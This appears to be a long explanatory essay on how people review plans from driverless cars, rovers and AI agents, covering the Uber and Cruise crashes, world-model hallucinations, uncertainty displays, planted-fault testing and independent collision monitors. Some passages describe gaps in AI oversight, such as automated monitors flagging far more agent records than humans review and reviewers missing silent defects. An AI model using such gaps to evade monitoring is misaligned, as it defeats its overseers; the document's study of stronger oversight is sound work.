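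The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had designed the software to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency and leave the response to the operator. But the software didn't alert the operator when the suppression began. Suppressing the braking was a bad choice made with a nearly correct model, so a preview could have shown it, but too late to help. The car was about 22 metres from the woman and needed about 21 metres to stop under the hardest braking.

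People at Uber already knew that pedestrians sometimes cross away from crosswalks, a possibility the software's model lacked. Test operators had occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training covered the danger. A reviewer would probably have had a better chance of finding the fault by checking a list of the software's assumptions about pedestrians than by watching its planned paths. After the crash, Uber changed the software to include crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

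### Cruise's taxi in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian who was crossing against the signal stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi ran over her, stopped for a fraction of a second, and then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath.

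A filing by Cruise (2024) contains a law firm's investigation and a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their timelines and criticised some of their conclusions.

The taxi's software correctly classified and tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian before the Nissan hit her. Almost two seconds before the impact, it predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path, not what might happen if they hit each other. A display of these predictions could have warned a supervisor to slow the taxi down, but the taxi had no driver or passengers, and nobody was monitoring it continuously.

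Slowing down could well have mattered. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided contact if it had braked 0.78 seconds before its impact, just after she landed in the lane. This supports Koopman's view that the taxi could have stopped in time, even though Exponent's summary says that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision.

The world model became badly wrong at the moment of impact. The pedestrian was so close that the lidar sensors used for tracking could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, and therefore classified the crash as a side impact. It responded to side impacts by pulling over to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software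 tried to move it further.

A preview made from that model would have shown a short, apparently clear path to a stopping place. Pulling over was reasonable in the situation the software had recorded, so a reviewer who saw only the preview would have had little reason to reject the plan. The taxi's left-side camera, however, showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them.

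Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact and received video and sound from the taxi. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one assistant saw "ped flung onto hood of AV" and could hear the bumps. The law firm couldn't interview the two assistants mentioned in those notes. They probably had the information the software lacked, but the taxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too soon for them to act on it.

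Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. That seems right when the car may have hit a person, because the software's record of the scene is least reliable just after an impact.

The taxi stopped dragging the pedestrian because her body interfered with a rear wheel and the software detected that the wheel was turning differently from the others, though it still had not recognised that she was there. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Like the slip checks on Opportunity, the wheel measurement revealed a problem only after the vehicle had begun to move.

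Cruise's staff then made a similar mistake with incomplete video. Shortly after midnight, its communications team drafted a statement that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. The longest video the company had at the time lasted 14 seconds and ended before the dragging. A contractor at the scene had seen blood two or three car lengths from where the taxi finally stopped.

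### When the simulator shares the planner's assumptions

Simulating a plan tests it against the simulator's model of the world, so it cannot reveal a wrong assumption that the planner and simulator share. Suppose a planner assumes that a road is dry and calculates that a car can stop from 50 km/h in 14 metres. On ice, with a seventh of the grip, the car would need 98 metres. A simulator that also assumes a dry road will still show the car stopping in 14 metres, and running it 1,000 times adds no evidence about whether the road is icy.

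Searching for a good plan can make this problem worse. Suppose a planner compares ten equally safe paths, and its estimate of each path's safety has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. It chooses the path with the best score, which is the one with the most favourable error. On average, that score is about 1.5 points too favourable. A simulator that uses the same estimates repeats the error, while an independent estimate would be right on average.

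The Uber test car in the Tempe crash came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. According to the NTSB, however, the simulation assumed ideal sensor operation. It therefore tested how the system would respond once it detected her, but couldn't establish whether it would have detected her that night.

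Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles, drove the same model of Volvo towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. This test is stronger evidence about detection because real sensors had to find a real object.

Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation could expose the old fault because it included her positions from the crash. Engineers who hadn't considered such a crossing might never have simulated one.

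### Convincing videos of the wrong future

Some developers train world models to predict what a camera will record if a vehicle or robot takes a particular action. The preview can then be a realistic video, but it may still be wrong. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026), a survey of this research, argues that visual fidelity is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. It doesn't seem necessary for checking a plan, however, since the rover drivers' plain animation was enough to expose an impending arm collision.

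*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) defines a hallucination as output that looks plausible but is disconnected from reality. It divides prediction into three stages. An encoder compresses the camera image, a second component predicts the next compressed state, and a decoder turns that state into an image. Each stage can fail in situations outside its training data, and later stages can amplify an early error. If the encoder leaves a pallet out of the compressed state, the decoder may produce a sharp image of an empty lane.

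Errors are more likely in longer forecasts because each predicted step builds on the previous ones, as *MEND* (2026) explains. If every step had an independent 1% chance of a serious error, a 50-step forecast would contain at least one about 40% of the time. *MEND* also describes predictions of states that could occur, but not as a result of the action taken. A robot's preview might show a cup in its gripper after a movement that would have missed the cup. A reviewer who checks only whether the final picture looks possible wouldn't catch this error.

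Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, measured this kind of failure in 186 simulated driving cases where another vehicle did something important, such as emerging from a side street or cutting in. Two driving models, Vista and DrivingWorld, each predicted the next second of video if its own car had braked or accelerated instead. Because the traffic was simulated, the researchers could rerun the same scene with the new action and record what would have happened.

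Each video's score ran from about 0, if it resembled a run in which the event never happened, to 1, if it matched the true outcome. Vista averaged 0.38 on one measure of image similarity and 0.33 on another, while DrivingWorld averaged 0.31 and 0.24. In one example, neither model showed a car that came out of a side street. In another, Vista removed a vehicle that should have cut in, and DrivingWorld left it in its original lane. The videos were fluent, so a viewer without the true recording might have noticed nothing wrong.

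The models had seen only the video from before the event, which didn't reveal whether or when a car would emerge, so they weren't necessarily bad at forecasting. If a car emerges on one approach in 20, a model that forecasts perfectly will still show an empty side street in 19 of 20 videos. A supervisor who watches one of those 19 sees a likely future, and could easily mistake it for evidence that no car is coming.

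When Zhang and colleagues added footage of what actually happened, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. Adding footage could help investigators who want to know what would have happened if a car had braked earlier, but not someone approving a plan in advance, because the footage doesn't exist yet.

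## Ways to make plan review catch more errors

Reviewers miss faulty plans for several reasons, and a design that fixes one can leave the others in place. Researchers have tested uncertainty displays in driving simulators, but most of the evidence for the other designs comes from airports, hospitals and office work.

### Showing how sure the software is

An ordinary path line looks just as definite when the software has low confidence in the path as when it has high confidence. If the line also showed the confidence level, drivers could reserve their attention for moments when it is low.

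*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, Ulm University, 2023) tested path lines that ran from blue for high certainty to red for low. In the first study, 280 people watched a simulated ride with one of 12 line designs or no lines. No design differed significantly from no lines in trust, perceived safety or mental workload. In the second study, another 238 people watched a recording of a real drive with the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. Those who saw the planned path trusted the car more (3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.41), but the graphics had no significant effect on overall situation awareness. Every line in the second study used the colours, so we can't tell from it what the colours added.

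Participants did not have to spot errors in either study, and one result suggests that such graphics can mislead. People who saw other vehicles' predicted paths rated the car's braking and steering higher, even though a person had driven it. The display also left out much of the uncertainty in the software's predictions. The software calculated six possible futures for each vehicle, but the researchers drew only the most probable one to avoid clutter. If the software gave a van a 40% chance of staying in its lane and a 35% chance of pulling out, viewers would see only the path that stayed in the lane.

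The evidence is better on how drivers use uncertainty information. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Transparency*, had 34 people ride in a simulated car on a foggy motorway while they searched for targets on a tablet. Half saw an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. Near the end, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle and asked the driver to take over with seven seconds left. At the most dangerous moment, drivers who saw the heartbeat were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, and the others 1.6 seconds. The heartbeat group had also looked at the road more and searched less as the fog thickened.

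The display took effort to use. Drivers who had it completed fewer searches even when the air was clear, and shortly before the takeover they spent about 12% of their viewing time looking at the heartbeat. In a later doctoral thesis, Kunze warns that drivers busy with something else will probably miss changes on displays they have to look at directly.

The experiment is good evidence that an uncertainty display can bring drivers' attention back to the road. But a car can measure fog, and this car signalled its failure. In a silent failure, the heartbeat would stay slow and the line would stay blue. Drivers who have learned to relax when the line is blue might then be worse off than drivers with a plain line.

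### A second plan, or a critic

Showing reviewers a second plan, to remind them that the first isn't the only option, may not help them catch errors. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that people who saw an AI's suggestion beside a contrasting one followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw a single suggestion. In those cases, both options were poor, and people chose the better of the two.

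Alternative routes could easily have the same weakness. If a pallet is missing from a truck's world model, the software may offer three routes that all run through it. Alternatives are more useful if they rest on different assumptions. The flight-planning software that treated its storm forecast as certain could have planned a second route with the storms 50 kilometres further east, where the gap between them might have closed. Reading the alternatives takes extra time, which a remote assistant may have but a driver at 50 km/h does not.

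A critiquing system reverses the usual order by having the person make a plan and the software look for faults in it, so no recommendation can shape the person's first assessment. The Canadian defence laboratory DRDC Valcartier points out that such software can work with limited knowledge. For example, a program that has only the position of a rover's body can still report that the arm will hit it, as the rover drivers' simulation did, without information about which rock is worth examining.

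The best-known test comes from blood banks, where technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood so that a transfusion will be compatible. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists using a critiquing system with technologists who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses. This is strong evidence that a critic is better than no help, but the study didn't compare the critic with a system that recommends an answer.

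A critic also needs somebody to make the plan. Rover drivers and airline dispatchers already make plans, but a supervising driver can't sketch a path every time the car has to go round a van. People may also assume that a plan is sound when the critic flags nothing, even though the critic doesn't check for every kind of fault.

### Asking for a judgement first

If making a whole plan takes too long, the reviewer can still record a judgement about the situation before seeing the software's plan. For example, a remote assistant might have to say what the vehicle ahead is doing before the screen shows the car's plan to pass it.

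Making a judgement before seeing an AI's answer doesn't fully protect the final judgement from the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and answered again. Across 560 estimates, for the same first judgement, the final answer was about 18 points higher when the AI's figure was 40 points higher. The AI's figure influenced answers whether it would make them better or worse, and its effect was stronger under time stress. The first answer still records what the person thought independently, so an organisation could send large disagreements to a second reviewer.

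The explanation people see after answering also matters. *Contrastive Explanations* tested one that compared the person's first choice with the AI's. People followed wrong advice as often as if they had seen the advice from the start, perhaps because an argument against their choice was especially persuasive.

Another approach is to leave some of the reasoning to the reviewer. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and received a suggested answer that was sometimes wrong. A partial explanation made them less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. The task resembles route planning, but participants could see every distance in the network, while a street can contain hazards that the display omits.

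Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 participants review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Some had to answer short questions about the plan before judging the result. Questions about the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental load. Participants thought "what if" questions were more helpful, but these worked less well, and asking both kinds may have been counterproductive.

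Displaying the assumptions may not be enough to make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Having to answer a question may well make people think harder than reading a list, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

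Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants in experiments at Harvard disliked designs that require this extra work, and that those who already tended to reason carefully benefited most. An employer can require these designs, but they still slow people down. Adding five seconds to a 15-second request would reduce the number of requests a remote assistant can answer by a quarter.

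### Data that the planner did not use

None of these designs can expose a fault that doesn't show up in the material the reviewer sees. The reviewer needs a separate view to catch it, such as the ground-level photographs that improved Claude's route for Perseverance. For a driverless car, that view could be video from a camera the planner doesn't use, or from a roadside camera on the far side of the van.

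The value of a separate view depends on how independent it is. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a standard model in which independent sources of evidence combine as

d′² = d₁² + d₂²

where d₁ and d₂ are the sensitivities that a reviewer would achieve with each source alone. Suppose both are 1.5. If reviewers keep false alarms to 1%, they catch 20% of faulty plans with one source and 42% with both. If the second source only repeats the first, they still catch 20%.

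Reviewers also have to know what to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that could reveal the fault, yet they felt confident. An assistant with six camera views could make the same mistake by glancing at all six without carefully checking the one that shows the oncoming lane.

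The evidence from vehicles consists of individual cases rather than experiments, so it can't show how many more faults a second camera would catch or whether the extra viewing time would be worthwhile.

### Planting faults, as airports do

Airport baggage screening has the longest record of testing reviewers on the job. In a practice called threat image projection, the X-ray system occasionally adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system shows whether the threat was artificial. It also notifies screeners when they miss an artificial one. This measures each screener's hit rate. It also makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback on misses, which reduced the effect of rarity in Kosovicheva's driving experiment.

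Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, covering 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added threats to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of these items, and those with higher scores on the artificial threats were significantly more likely to find the real ones.

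This is field evidence that planted faults can identify weaker reviewers, but the scores overstated performance because screeners detected artificial threats more often than real items. The airport had no comparison group without planted threats, so the researchers couldn't measure how much planting them improved detection. They also had no false alarm rates, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

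Some artificial threats are easy to spot because they look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything around it, and screeners found these badly aligned threats more easily. The effect was small: without it, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Planted driving faults could also be too easy to spot if they show the path swerving into a wall when real faults usually involve a misjudged gap.

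A fair individual score also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in ability rather than chance. They needed about 100 tests per screener to reach 0.7, a common minimum for rough comparisons. A test k times as long has a reliability of

r₂ = k · r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) · r₁)

so doubling it to 200 raises reliability from 0.7 to 0.82. Once the average hit rate exceeded 90%, screeners' scores were so close together that even 0.7 took up to 189 tests.

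If faults were planted at the airport's rate, a remote assistant who reviews a plan every 15 seconds would see 100 of them in about 14 hours of steady work, while a rover planner who reviews one plan a day would need more than nine years. Rover teams could still test themselves on old drives, but a company can't plant a dangerous path in a moving car to see whether the driver intervenes. Companies therefore have to test drivers in simulators or on test tracks.

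To estimate reviewers' sensitivity, a test needs sound plans as well as faulty ones. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 faulty and 100 sound cases leave a wide margin of error. If reviewers catch half the faulty cases and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones, their true hit rate at a 5% false alarm rate could be anywhere from 31% to 69%. With 400 sound cases, the range narrows to 38% to 62%.

Planting errors also works outside airports. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of correct assessments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting errors in AI agents' work to detect declining judgement. For remote driving assistance, the main practical requirement is to reliably stop a planted plan from reaching a vehicle if the assistant approves it. Companies would also need other kinds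 of unannounced tests, because Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no artificial threat.

### Asking only when risk or doubt is high

A company can raise the share of faulty plans that reviewers see by removing most of the sound ones instead of adding faults. Driverless taxis already do this by requesting help only in ambiguous situations.

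Suppose 10 of 10,000 plans are faulty, and the software sends 200 plans for review, including 6 of the faulty ones. Faulty plans then make up 3% of what the reviewer sees instead of 0.1%. A reviewer who catches 80% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound plans stops about 5 faulty plans and 10 sound ones. The reviewer who checked all 10,000 plans and caught 46% of the faulty ones also stopped about 5, but wrongly rejected 50 sound plans and had to review 50 times as many plans.

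However, even a perfect reviewer can't stop the four faulty plans that the software doesn't send, and those are likely to include the silent failures. Much can depend on the filter. For example, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work a week, and that people review about 50. There is almost no chance that a person will see a problem the monitors miss.

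Systems that are about equally good at a task can differ in how well they select work for human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying its own doubtful answers.

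Designers can rely less on the software's self-assessment by basing some requests for review on the place or the manoeuvre. For example, a car could request review before passing any large stopped vehicle on a school route in the morning, even if its software classifies the vehicle as a lorry with very high confidence. Such rules catch only dangers that someone anticipated, and they add requests at busy times, when assistants may already have a backlog.

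### Automatic checks that need no reviewer

Some faults leave no time for a person to respond, and others appear only after the machine starts to move. A separately built collision monitor can deal with many of the faults that leave no time. It measures the distance to the nearest object in the vehicle's path and brakes when that distance falls below

v · t + v² / (2a) + margin

where v is the speed, t the monitor's reaction time and a the braking rate. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit is about 17 metres plus the margin. The monitor doesn't have to recognise the object or predict what it will do, so it could brake for a pedestrian whom the main software keeps reclassifying.

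The monitor has to be independent of the main software. If it takes its list of objects from that software, it will miss the same pallet the software missed. If it has its own radar but the same person wrote the rules for both systems, a wrong assumption could still affect both. It also has to stay switched on, unlike Volvo's emergency braking in Uber's test car.

False alarms are the monitor's main drawback. In a fleet that drives four million miles a week, one unnecessary emergency stop every 10,000 miles adds up to 400 a week, and each could cause a rear-end crash. Engineers therefore tend to make the monitor wait until a collision is nearly certain, which can be too late to avoid it.

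For faults that appear during movement, the system can compare what happens with what it predicted:

error = |measured value − predicted value|

and stop if the error exceeds a limit. Suppose a car brakes gently from 50 km/h and expects to have slowed to 44.6 km/h after half a second. On ice with a seventh of the normal grip, it is still travelling at about 48 km/h. The difference reveals that the road is not as the software assumed, even though no camera showed the ice.

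The measurement must be independent of the assumption it is meant to test, which Opportunity's wheel counts at Purgatory were not. A limit also detects a fault only after the machine has encountered it. That works well for a rover that can stop and wait for instructions, but less well for a car already sliding on a bend.

### Dividing the work with people

Automatic checks suit quantities that a sensor can measure and that need a response within a fraction of a second. People are more useful for judging what a plan means. A collision monitor wouldn't have stopped the Waymo car from passing the school bus in Austin. A force limit can stop a robot arm from crushing a hand, but not from serving the wrong cup.

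People can also set the limits in advance, as the rover drivers did for slip. A taxi company's engineers could decide how much space to leave beside a parked van, so that a remote assistant doesn't have to judge the gap from video each time.

If automatic checks work well, though, reviewers may lose the skills they need when the checks fail. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found growths called adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. Changes in patients or effort could explain some of the drop, but it is still a reason to measure how well reviewers perform without their tools.

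Gan and Gan also simulated an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. With a weak automatic checker, people and checker together caught 86.8% of errors, and people caught 75.0% when the checker first failed. With a much better checker, the two together caught 99.3%, but people caught 21.5% when the checker first failed, because the organisation had stopped paying for routine practice. These numbers come from a model, not a real workplace.

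The nuclear industry requires practice instead of leaving it to each company's budget. US reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter to keep their active status, and they take an operating test every year. A company with remote assistants could set a similar minimum for reviewing plans without automatic warnings. It could also tell assistants to object more readily when the warnings are down. In Gan and Gan's model, allowing 20% false alarms instead of 5% raised detection from 21.5% to 50.6% just after the better checker failed, but also stopped four times as many sound plans.
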